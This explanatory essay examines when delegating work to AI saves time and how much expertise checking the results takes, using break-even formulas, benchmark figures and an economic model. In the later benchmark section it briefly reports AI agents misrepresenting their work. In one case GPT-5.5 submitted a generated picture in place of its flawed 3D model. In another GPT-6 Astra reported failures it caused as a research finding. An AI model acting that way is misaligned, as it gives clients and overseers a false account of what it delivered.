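# When delegating a task to AI saves time, and when it takes an expert to check the result

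## What it takes to hand a task to AI

Delegating to AI means giving an AI system a whole task, or a separable part of one, and getting back a result. The system may be a chatbot that answers in a single reply, or an AI agent that carries out many steps by itself, such as opening files, running programs and editing spreadsheet cells, before it reports back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that delegation transfers authority as well as work, which raises the question of who is responsible for the outcome. A lawyer or accountant who delegates a task to AI is still responsible for the result.

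Delegating a task to AI replaces doing it with four other kinds of work. Formulating is working out and writing down what the AI should do, including the context it needs. Dispatching is sending the task to the AI and either waiting or attending to it while it works. Checking, which the literature often calls verification, is finding out whether the result is right and good enough to use. Repair is correcting a faulty result by hand, with a new prompt, or by doing the task again. How these steps go depends a good deal on whether the person is an expert, who could do the task to standard without AI, or a novice, who could not.

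### One spreadsheet task, done twice

Suppose a retail company wants to know how much its net sales grew in each region this year. Its workbook has a sheet of monthly sales by store, a sheet of refunds, and a list that matches stores to regions. Last year's regional figures come from a finished report. An expert in the finance department and a novice each give the job to an AI agent.

The expert writes half a page of instructions, specifying that "net" means after refunds and before sales tax, and that a refund counts in the month the company paid it. The novice types "show me sales growth by region", unaware that there are choices to make. This step takes effort even for the expert, because much of what an experienced person knows is tacit. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, describes formulating as a cycle in which people write a prompt, see the result, and discover what they left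 out. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, watched eight people work with an experimental agent in Excel. Three of them struggled to turn their goals into instructions and left key decisions to the agent. Five of the eight had more than five years of spreadsheet experience, so the difficulty is probably not confined to beginners.

While the agent runs, both people can do something else, but by the time anyone looks, it has made every decision about rows, columns and formulas. Sabouri and colleagues built an agent called Pista that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that later steps depend on. In a trial with 16 people, users caught errors that the researchers believed a review of the finished sheet would have missed. But watching takes time too, and participants in the earlier study complained that very small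 steps interrupted their work.

Suppose the expert and the novice get back the same table, which shows sales in the North region growing 9 percent, from 20.0 million to 21.8 million. That figure is wrong because one northern store moved premises in the spring and so has two rows in the store list, and the agent's formula counted its 1.4 million of sales twice. The expert adds up the regions, gets 61.4 million, and checks this against the company total in the general ledger, which is 60.0 million. Looking for the difference, the expert finds a store with sales of exactly 1.4 million, and then its duplicate row. Removing the duplicate lowers North's growth to 2 percent. The novice sees plausible percentages and no error messages, perhaps asks the agent whether it is sure, and sends the table on.

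Double counting is common enough that *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of 321 tasks built from real financial workbooks, includes it among ten types of planted error. In the test's financial-modelling tasks, the best of eight models got 90 percent of the required cells right, but only 34 percent of its workbooks were entirely right. The same model fully succeeded 12 percent of the time when asked to find and fix errors in a workbook without being told where they were. Those models date from early 2026, and newer ones do better. Vals AI gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 76.7 percent on a different test of Excel modelling, though part of that test awards partial credit. In Artificial Analysis' *Introducing AA-AnalystAgent*, the best model answered 54 percent of analysis tasks correctly on all five attempts. So a delegated workbook may well be mostly right, which gives its reader little reason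 to suspect any particular cell.

### The two claims

The expertise claim is that AI helps people who can check a result and rebuild it from first principles, and harms people who cannot. In *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, Mishra applies this to teachers, arguing that experts quietly fix what AI gives them, while novices often do not recognise that anything is wrong. Mishra draws on interviews by Neil Selwyn, Marita Ljungqvist and Anders Sonesson with 57 secondary school teachers in Sweden and Australia. These teachers described a great deal of rewriting, which supports the part about experts fixing AI output. However, they all had experience with AI tools and felt confident using them. The part about novices is Mishra's own inference.

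Delegating a task to AI may take longer than doing it yourself, once you count the time spent writing the request, sending it, and checking and fixing the result. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that because lawyers owe the court accuracy, any gain in speed from AI brings a matching duty to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that where mistakes are serious, the overall cost of monitoring an AI may make a human the cheaper choice. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no new empirical evidence and that firms use AI for only some parts of a file. These objections seem fair, and Yuvaraj's own newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), presents the idea as a hypothesis.

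Either claim can hold without the other. The finance expert may catch the double count and still spend longer than it would have taken to build the table by hand. The novice saves an afternoon but reports a wrong number. Whether the expert saves time depends heavily on the success rate, the share of attempts in which the AI's result is acceptable as delivered. At the break-even success rate, delegating takes exactly as long as doing the task oneself.

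### Looking right, being right, and being fixable

Rebuilding from first principles means working forward again from the inputs without relying on the AI's answer. Examples include recomputing a report's figure from the raw data, rederiving a doubtful step in a proof, and tracing a bug to the line of code that causes it. The expert did this by tracing the 1.4 million figure back to a duplicated row.

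Judging that a result looks right is a much weaker test, because it relies only on surface features such as the layout, the confident wording and the sensible size of the numbers. Generation produces plausibility, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) puts it, and a checker has to establish reliability. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) cites research finding that undergraduates can be poor at judging whether a purported proof is valid, and that some went by its format and use of symbols instead of its logic.

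Surface checks can catch implausible results. The data analysts in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) often began with quick sanity checks, which would have alerted even the novice to a growth rate of 900 percent, but a wrong rate of 9 percent would look plausible. To go further, the analysts had to understand how sums, averages and counts behave when the data fall into groups, which is where the retail table went wrong. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns that a spreadsheet's structure is harder to inspect when AI wrote its formulas and they were "generated rather than understood", and that AI can repeat the same error consistently. When it does, comparing one row with the next won't reveal the error.

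People who check AI output also aren't necessarily good at checking it. In a survey of university students, *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6 percent endorsed verifying AI output, but the students reported less growth in their ability to judge whether it was accurate.

Noticing an error and repairing it take different abilities. If the novice has the ledger total, subtraction will show that the table is off by 1.4 million, but finding the duplicate row requires understanding how the three sheets fit together. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) makes the same distinction about software that highlights doubtful sentences, since the lawyer still has to find the correct fact and make the edit. Someone who notices an error but cannot repair it can ask a colleague,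 give up on the result, or prompt again. Prompting again sometimes works well. One public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) got a wrong answer about the Washington State code from ChatGPT, kept "babysitting" it, and had the right answer fairly quickly. But each new result also needs checking, and a person who could not say what was wrong with the old table will have trouble judging whether the new one is better.

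Conversely, an expert who could fix the fault in a minute may never look for it. Stein's essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, whose byline also credits three AI tools, describes automation bias, the tendency to check a system less when it usually performs well. Stein thinks experts are partly protected because they have an internal standard to compare the output with. Non-experts may not know what a good result looks like, and may not notice a failure.

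### When checking is easier than doing the work

Some results are far easier to check than to produce. Suppose an AI gives *x* = 12 as a solution to *x*² − 5*x* − 84 = 0. Someone who has forgotten how to solve quadratics can still substitute 12 for *x* and confirm that 144 − 60 − 84 = 0. Osano calls such checks bounded and concedes that they sometimes let a student confirm a result the student could not have produced. The claim that checking takes expertise therefore doesn't hold for every task.

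Substituting 12 into the same equation confirms with arithmetic that 12 is a solution, but it doesn't reveal the second solution, −7. Checking that no solution is missing takes some knowledge of quadratics. One of Osano's examples of an unbounded check is deciding whether a population follows an exponential law or one that levels off. Substitution can't settle that, and the checker needs roughly the competence it would take to build the model.

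Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares how long tasks take to do with how long they take to check. A sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check. Checking someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also says that any layperson can quickly check whether a website works. This is true of whether its buttons work, but less true of whether it leaks users' passwords.

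Some errors in a legal argument are easier to catch than others. A search of a case database will expose a precedent the AI has invented. If the AI has cited a real case for something the case does not say, somebody has to read the case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) finds that AI models struggle with this check and accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

Omissions are harder to catch, because there is nothing on the page to look up. Farzi and colleagues observe that a lawyer checking a summary of a deposition (a transcript of sworn testimony before trial) needs a full list of the relevant facts to see which are missing. To make that list, the lawyer has to read the transcript, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The transcripts in the paper's sample average about 3,760 lines.

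Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a second AI model could check clinical notes. They gave eight designs of AI judge pairs of notes, one sound and one flawed, and measured how reliably each judge scored the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Detection improved when the system first listed every fact in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. People may not have the same difficulty with omissions, since the paper cites a study in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors. But people also need something to compare the note with.

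Preparation can make a result easier to check. Wei gives the example of test cases written in advance, so that anyone can run a program against them. The ledger total does the same for the sales table. If a company gives its novices that total to match, they need less skill to check the table.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Long before generative AI, people suspected that supervising a task requires practice in doing it. The classic statement of this idea is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must monitor the system and take over when it fails. But skill decays without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also need more skill than usual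 when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

Monitoring is also difficult. Even a highly motivated person can keep watch over a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. If the company installed the computer because it decides better than people do, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarizes the point, an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. The first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had built as manual operators, and Bainbridge also worried that their successors would never have the chance to build those skills.

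Generative AI moves people from producing content to evaluating it, according to research reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). A finance expert who delegates every regional table for five years may lose their sense of where such tables go wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study in which airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. The parallel with office work is close because checking AI output depends on thinking skills.

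Bainbridge's argument applies less well to spreadsheets where it depends on time pressure. Plant operators and pilots have minutes or seconds to act, while someone checking a spreadsheet can take longer, and Bainbridge acknowledges that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. But the checker still needs time to understand the work. Manual operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a sense of what the plant was doing, and someone who opens an agent's finished workbook has to build up the same kind of picture. Bainbridge also reports a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

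### The case that novices gain most

A good argument against the expertise claim is that novices gain more from AI than experts do. An expert gains little except speed, while novices get formulas, legal vocabulary or a working program that they couldn't have produced alone. The fair comparison for a novice's table is the one the novice would have made without AI, which might contain the double count and other mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice working alone gets 40 tables in 100 right, an expert 95 and the AI 75. A novice who passes on every AI result unread then goes from 40 correct tables to 75, and an expert who does the same drops from 95 to 75.

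Much depends on who deals with the other 25. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-made learning materials in a university course, uses the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort it takes to tell usable output from unusable. It argues that the benefits of AI shift toward stronger students when learners must screen the material themselves, and that weaker students gain most when an expert has screened it beforehand. If so, novices can benefit a lot from AI if someone else checks the output.

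A defender of the expertise claim would add that a novice who struggles through the refunds sheet by hand and produces a bad table knows it is shaky, and will probably ask a colleague to check it before it goes to the board. The same person may see no reason to have the AI agent's table checked, because it looks clean.

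## Calculating when delegation saves time

A little algebra gives the break-even success rate, above which delegating saves time.

Let *H* be the time a person would need to do the task alone. Each attempt to delegate it takes time *W* to write the prompt, *I* to wait for the AI and *C* to check the result, and succeeds with probability *P*. Assume for now that the person notices every error, every attempt has the same chance of success, and the person does nothing else while waiting.

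### The break-even condition

Suppose the person keeps retrying until the AI succeeds, and let *N* be the average number of attempts this takes. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − *P* it fails and leaves the person where they began, so *N* = 1 + (1 − *P*)*N*. Solving for *N* gives 1/*P*, and the average cost of retrying is

(*W* + *I* + *C*) / *P*

Alternatively, the person gives the AI a single try and does the task by hand if it fails. They always pay for the attempt, and they also pay *H* in a fraction 1 − *P* of cases, so the average cost is

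*W* + *I* + *C* + (1 − *P*)*H*

Retrying beats doing the task oneself when (*W* + *I* + *C*)/*P* is less than *H*. Multiplying both sides by *P* turns this into

*W* + *I* + *C* < *PH*

Trying the AI once takes less time than doing the task oneself when *W* + *I* + *C* + (1 − *P*)*H* < *H*, which simplifies to *W* + *I* + *C* < *PH*. In the simplified form, the left side is the time an attempt takes, and the right side is the work it saves on average. The break-even success rate is therefore (*W* + *I* + *C*)/*H*.

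Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, while delegating it takes 10 minutes to write a prompt, 5 minutes of waiting and 15 minutes of checking. Each attempt takes 30 minutes, so delegation breaks even at a success rate of 50 percent. Retrying after a failure is faster on average than switching to manual work only above that rate. If the AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, retrying until it succeeds takes 37.5 minutes on average, compared with 42 minutes for trying once and doing the task by hand if that fails. At a 40 percent success rate, the averages are 75 and 66 minutes.

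The programmer Glyph (2025) published a version of this formula that allows for retries in *The Futzing Fraction*. Glyph divides the time an attempt takes by *PH*, so that any result above 1 means a loss, and adds a term *E* for the price of the AI, converted into working time. In Glyph's example, a task takes 45 minutes without AI, and each attempt with AI takes 11 minutes: 5 to write the prompt, 1 to wait and 5 to check. The result is 0.49 if the AI needs two attempts on average, 0.98 if it needs four and 1.22 if it needs five. Glyph considers these numbers comically generous to AI, and expects *P* to be one half at best, because people almost always have to prompt more than once. That estimate, from August 2025, now looks too pessimistic for many tasks.

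Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, describes the same trade-off in words in *Management as AI superpower* (One Useful Thing, 2026). His "AI Process Time" combines *W*, *I* and *C*. In one example, a task takes an hour to do and its result takes half an hour to check, and he advises delegating it only if success is very likely. That seems slightly too strict, because if prompting and waiting take 5 minutes in total, the break-even success rate is 58 percent.

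### Experts have less time to save

Mollick argues that expertise helps with every part of delegation, because experts give better instructions, notice more errors and correct them better. A reader with 20 years of experience running software infrastructure replied on One Useful Thing that they catch the AI's errors in that field within seconds, but that the time they need to evaluate marketing copy "balloons". Expertise therefore lowers *C* and probably raises *P*, but it also lowers *H*, which leaves less time to save.

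The table compares an expert and a novice who each spend 10 minutes on a prompt. The AI answers immediately and succeeds 60 percent of the time. All figures are invented.

| | Expert | Novice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing the task alone | 30 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Writing the prompt | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Checking the result | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Break-even success rate | 67% | 29% |
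| Average time with retrying | 33 minutes | 117 minutes |

Delegating saves the novice about two hours but takes the expert 3 minutes longer than doing the task alone, even though the expert checks the result six times as fast. If the expert's better instructions raised the success rate to 80 percent, delegating would take the expert 25 minutes and save 5 minutes.

A novice by definition cannot do the task to standard, so the novice's 240 minutes might include the time to learn how, or might be the time it takes to produce something worse. For some tasks, no realistic amount of time would be enough, and the alternatives to AI are paying someone else or leaving the task undone.

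### The cost of unnoticed errors

The novice's average of 117 minutes depends on the novice noticing every error. In 100 first attempts, the AI gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A novice who noticed 30 percent of the errors would catch 12 of the wrong results and accept the other 28.

Overlooking errors makes delegation look faster. The novice now accepts 88 of 100 results and retries only 12, so the average time falls from 117 minutes to 80. A study that measured time without grading the work would record a larger productivity gain for people who noticed fewer errors. Yet 32 percent of the novice's final results are wrong. An expert who notices 95 percent of errors would accept only 2 faulty results in 100 first attempts.

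To include this in the formula, let *D* be the share of errors the person notices, and let *L* be the average cost of an unnoticed error, in working time. Each attempt then has a probability (1 − *P*)(1 − *D*) of ending in a wrong result that the person accepts. Call this probability *U*. The person stops retrying once they accept a result, right or wrong, which happens with probability *P* + *U*, so the average cost is

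(*W* + *I* + *C* + *UL*) / (*P* + *U*)

For this novice, *U* is 0.28, and delegating saves time compared with 240 minutes of work as long as an unnoticed error wastes less than about 8.4 hours. An error in a draft that colleagues will discuss next week may well waste less than that, but one in published accounts could waste far more.

This calculation still assumes that the novice working alone makes no errors, which understates the benefit of delegating. If the novice alone would get one task in five wrong, delegation saves time as long as an error wastes less than about 23 hours. If the novice alone would be wrong more than 32 percent of the time, delegation is both faster and more accurate, however much time an error wastes.

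The AI's errors may do more damage than the novice's own, because nobody suspects them, and the damage often falls on someone else. Glyph describes a junior developer who asks an AI about the system the team is building and doesn't notice that the answer is wrong. The junior builds on that answer, and eventually a senior colleague has to sort out the confusion, possibly after arguing with the junior, who may trust the AI more. From then on, two people are working on the problem, so each hour uses two hours of work. Asking the AI might still look quick if only the junior's time is counted.

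Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model no longer consist of simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. If they are also harder to notice, *D* falls as *P* rises. A novice can still end up accepting fewer wrong results. If the success rate rose from 60 to 80 percent while the novice's detection rate fell to zero, the novice would accept 20 wrong results in 100 first attempts instead of 28.

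A checker can also make the opposite mistake and reject good work. If the AI succeeds 80 percent of the time and the checker wrongly rejects a tenth of its correct results, the effective success rate falls to 72 percent, and the extra attempts take time.

### When the AI keeps failing at the same task

The average time with retries is (*W* + *I* + *C*)/*P* only if each attempt has the same chance of success. But an AI that fails at a task once may be unable to do it at all. In the earlier example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and each AI attempt takes 30 minutes, with an 80 percent success rate. If the AI always succeeds at 80 percent of such tasks and never at the other 20 percent, someone who gives up after five failures spends 30 minutes on each task the AI can do. On each of the others, they spend 150 minutes on failed attempts and 60 doing the work themselves. They average 66 minutes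 per task, which is longer than the 60 it takes without AI. Giving up after one failure keeps the average at 42 minutes.

Retries can also go better than the first attempt. Glyph notes that a person can learn from the faulty result how to improve the prompt, and that the earlier exchange gives the model more context. A second prompt may also take less time to write. After a failure, the person should compare the time another attempt would take with *H* times the chance that the attempt will succeed, which may be much higher or lower than the original *P*.

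People are probably bad at estimating whether delegation saves time. Glyph compares prompting to playing a slot machine. People forget a wasted ten minutes, but a ten-minute prompt that replaces four hours of work feels wonderful, even if they had already spent six hours on other prompts. Glyph therefore expects people to overestimate *P*, the chance that the output is correct, and underestimate *C*, the time needed to check it, and suggests setting a time limit before starting. People may also underestimate *C* because they often judge a colleague's answer by whether it uses the field's vocabulary properly, and AI models have learned that vocabulary well enough that even their wrong answers sound expert.

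### Using the waiting time and reusing the instructions

Counting *I* in full assumes that people do nothing else useful while they wait. In the 60-minute example, doing other useful work during the 5-minute wait lowers the break-even success rate from 50 percent to 42 percent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that AI assistance lets people get something useful done "while you are doing other stuff".

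Waiting time matters more with recent agents, which can run for a long time. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a set of nine benchmarks. If the user sat idle for those 45 minutes, an attempt at the 60-minute task would take 70 minutes of their time, so delegation couldn't save time at any success rate. O'Shei suggests keeping such models for overnight batches and for problems that cheaper models can't solve.

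A faster model also saves much more time for someone who would otherwise sit idle while it runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. If we treat these scores as success rates and assume that each attempt takes 10 minutes to prompt and 15 to check, the retrying formula shows that the newer model saves an idle user about an hour per task, but saves less than 4 minutes for a user who fills the wait with other work. These are extremes, since switching between jobs takes some time and attention.

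The expense of running the AI can also reduce the savings from delegation. The Fable 5.2 tasks cost an average of $26.54 each, which equals about 27 minutes of work for an employee who costs $60 an hour. Adding that to the 25 minutes of prompting and checking raises the break-even success rate for a 60-minute task to 86 percent. Glyph's *E* is therefore no longer always negligible, although most office tasks probably need far less computation than these benchmarks.

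Reusing instructions spreads the time spent writing them over several tasks. Suppose the person needs an hour to write complete instructions for a monthly report that takes an hour to produce by hand. Delegating a single report can't save time, because writing the instructions takes as long as producing the report. Over twelve reports, the writing takes 5 minutes per report. If checking each report takes 15 minutes and the person does other work during the wait, the break-even success rate is 33 percent. The person might also reduce *C* by reusing a check, such as comparing the sales total with the ledger.

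Some organisations have already written the instructions for other reasons. Mollick finds that software developers' requirements documents, film directors' shot lists and the US Marines' five-paragraph orders all work well as prompts. Someone who would have written such a document for a human colleague anyway can leave most of *W* out of the calculation.

### Can the instructions take as long as the work?

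Glyph expects *W* to be negligible next to *H*, but there is an argument for the opposite view that is familiar to programmers. A specification that leaves nothing open has to contain every decision the work involves, and a program specification that complete is itself a program. If so, writing a full specification takes about as long as doing the task, so *W* is close to *H* and delegation can't save time even if the AI never fails.

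The argument is strongest for work that consists mostly of decisions. A manager who asks an AI for a reference letter has to supply the employee's strengths, the anecdotes that illustrate them and the degree of enthusiasm, which together make up most of the letter. The argument is much weaker when a few decisions determine a lot of routine work. The finance expert's half page of instructions defined "net sales", but the agent still had to match stores to regions and write the formulas.

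Instructions only need to settle questions where the person cares about the answer and the AI would probably guess wrong. Mollick got a complete adventure game, including the artwork, from one short prompt, and points out that this worked because any good adventure game would do. Most real work has a more specific goal. How much to write depends on how much each extra minute of writing raises the success rate. In the 60-minute example, suppose that a 2-minute prompt succeeds half the time, a 10-minute prompt 80 percent of the time and a 30-minute prompt 95 percent of the time. Including retries, the average times are 44, 37.5 and 53 minutes, so the 10-minute prompt is fastest overall and the 30-minute prompt is slowest.

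AI can also help write the instructions. One reader of One Useful Thing has Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, interview the user with multiple-choice questions and then write the specification. This could help a novice who did not know there were choices to make, such as whether to subtract refunds, but the novice still has to answer the questions correctly. Another reader objected to counting *W* as pure overhead, because explaining an idea to a person or an AI often leads to a better idea. When that happens, the person would have needed some of the time spent on the prompt anyway.

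### Success rates on professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) was an early attempt to measure these quantities across many professions. Experienced professionals and AI models did the same tasks, in fields from finance to medicine, and other experts judged the results. OpenAI calculated the time for delegation much like the single try above, adding the time to review the AI's work and the time to redo it when it fell short. Mollick reports that the tasks took experts seven hours on average, that checking took one hour, and that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human experts 72 percent of the time. Checking and redoing would then take an average of 1 + 0.28 × 7, or about 3 hours, so a single try saves about 4 hours, minus the time for prompting and waiting. Mollick puts the saving at 3 hours, which would be right if prompting and waiting took about an hour.

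The 72 percent only roughly approximates *P*. A client may be able to use work as is even if it was judged slightly worse than an expert's, and may have to fix an error in work that was judged better.

Scores also depend on which tasks the test includes. The evaluation company Mercor wrote additional tasks in the style of GDPval and compared five models on both sets. The models scored between 79 and 86 percent on the original public tasks, and between 58 and 65 percent on Mercor's extended version. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the original (78.6 percent) and highest on the extended version (65.3 percent). The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the public ones. For a seven-hour task with two hours of overhead, Fable 5's lower score would cut the saving from a single try from 3.5 hours to 2.6.

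The Remote Labor Index tests AI on longer jobs. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale AI reported that the best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects. Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November.

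Multiplying each success rate by 11.5 hours gives the most time a person could spend on prompting, idle waiting and checking without losing time overall.

| Best agent | Success rate | Time available per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 17 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1% | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 4 hours 45 minutes |

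Seventeen minutes is barely enough to read a client's brief and open the files, so delegating whole projects of this kind made little sense in October 2025. Nearly five hours is enough to check many of them carefully. The AI still fails at most projects, but delegation can break even at a success rate far below 50 percent when the work is long and checking it is comparatively quick. The table applies an average success rate to a typical project, which would be misleading if the AI succeeded much less often on longer projects. 新智元 reports that, on this index, projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI.

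Waiting could easily use up the five hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a mid-2026 setup in which each project could run for up to 24 hours. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The Center for AI Safety said this loop turned extra spending into better work.

AI review did much worse as a replacement for the final human check. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an AI judge opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. Although the developers had calibrated it on older models, it overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, 新智元 reports. On a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its untextured, misshapen 3D model. A checker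 has to open the model in suitable software and look at it to discover this. So AI review can raise *P*, but someone still has to spend *C* checking the result.

The research group Epoch AI applied a stricter standard to its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt, no human help and about the same context as a new employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees.

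Using 0.65 as *P* in the formula would be wrong. Hong and colleagues stress that a person would have to find and fix each remaining mistake, and that Epoch would reject or send back every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. Some of the mistakes were also fundamental. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Correcting this requires rerunning the experiment.

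Still, delegation can save time even when the success rate is near zero, because repairing a result may be quicker than starting over. If *R* is the average time to repair a faulty result, a single try takes an average of *W* + *I* + *C* + (1 − *P*)*R*. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write by hand. If prompting and checking take two hours and repairs take five, delegating saves three hours even if the AI never produces an acceptable report.

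How long an AI's draft takes to fix depends on its faults. In early 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse some data and write an article about it. Ho recounts in *How close is AI to taking my job?* that the draft looked fine at first but had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. The calculation has already changed for simpler work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. It now partly automates that step.

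## A model of why checking skill divides workers

The break-even formulas treat the share of errors a person notices as fixed, but people decide how hard to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that decision mathematically. A worker chooses whether to delegate a task and how much effort to spend checking the result, and the employer bears part of the loss from any errors. In this model, the same AI improves some workers' results and worsens others', even though every worker makes the best choice for themselves.

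### The worker's choice

The worker picks two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *d*, is the chance that they delegate a given task to the AI instead of doing it by hand. The second, *s*, is the effort they put into checking.

As in the break-even formulas, *P* is the AI's success rate and *D* is the share of its errors that the worker notices. *H* is still what the task takes to do by hand, but now in units of effort instead of minutes. The worker's success rate by hand is *q*. A worker who notices an error discards the AI's result and redoes the task by hand, which takes the full effort *H* and succeeds with probability *q*.

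A task can therefore end well in three ways. The worker does it by hand and succeeds, the AI succeeds, or the AI fails and the worker notices and redoes the task correctly. Adding up the three probabilities gives

success rate = (1 − *d*)*q* + *dP* + *d*(1 − *P*)*Dq*

The average cost to the worker is

cost = (1 − *d*)*H* + *d*[*s* + (1 − *P*)*DH*]

The full model also has a term for the cost of using the AI, which is zero in the paper's main example. In that example the share of errors noticed is

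*D* = 1 − 1/(1 + 2*as*)

where *a* is the worker's checking skill. Without effort the worker notices nothing, and each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. At full effort, a worker with *a* = 0.1 notices 17 percent of errors and one with *a* = 1 notices 67 percent.

The worker gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and also bears 30 percent of the worker's effort cost, for instance through pay. A correct result is therefore worth 14 more than a wrong one to the worker, and 26 more to the employer. The worker maximises their own payoff, and the paper defines a worker's quality as the employer's resulting payoff.

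### Two workers with the same AI

In the paper's example, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. A worker who needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand gets a payoff of 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2. Delegating without checking gives them 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, because they save 2.5 units of effort and lose only 1.4 through extra errors.

Whether the worker should also check the AI's result depends on how much noticing an error is worth. Redoing a failed task costs 2.5 and has a 75 percent chance of succeeding, which is worth 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 to the worker. Each error noticed is therefore worth 10.5 − 2.5 = 8. Since the AI fails 35 percent of the time, noticing every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task.

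A worker with *a* = 0.1 gains only 0.56 units per unit of effort from the first bit of checking, and less from later bits. This worker delegates everything and checks nothing, so their success rate falls from 75 to 65 percent.

With *a* = 1, the first bit of checking returns 5.6 units per unit of effort. The worker keeps checking until the return drops to 1, at an effort of about 0.68. At that point they notice 58 percent of the errors, and their success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.577 × 0.75, or about 80 percent.

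The table applies the same calculation to other levels of skill.

| Checking skill *a* | Checking effort | Errors noticed | Success rate | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any, working by hand | none | none | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 6% | 66% | 3.11 | 5.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 3.55 | 7.34 |
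| 1.0 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.03 | 8.48 |

Every worker in the table is better off with AI than without it, but the employer is better off only when the worker's checking skill is above about 0.37.

### Not checking can be the rational choice

In the model, the worker with *a* = 0.1 knows exactly how often the AI fails, but doesn't check its work because, for them, the burden of checking outweighs the benefit. This result doesn't depend on the worker being lazy or gullible.

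Forcing them to check wouldn't solve the employer's problem either. At full effort they would notice 17 percent of errors and reach a success rate of 69 percent, which is still worse than working by hand. If they could do the task themselves instead, the usual advice to check AI output carefully is bad advice for them.

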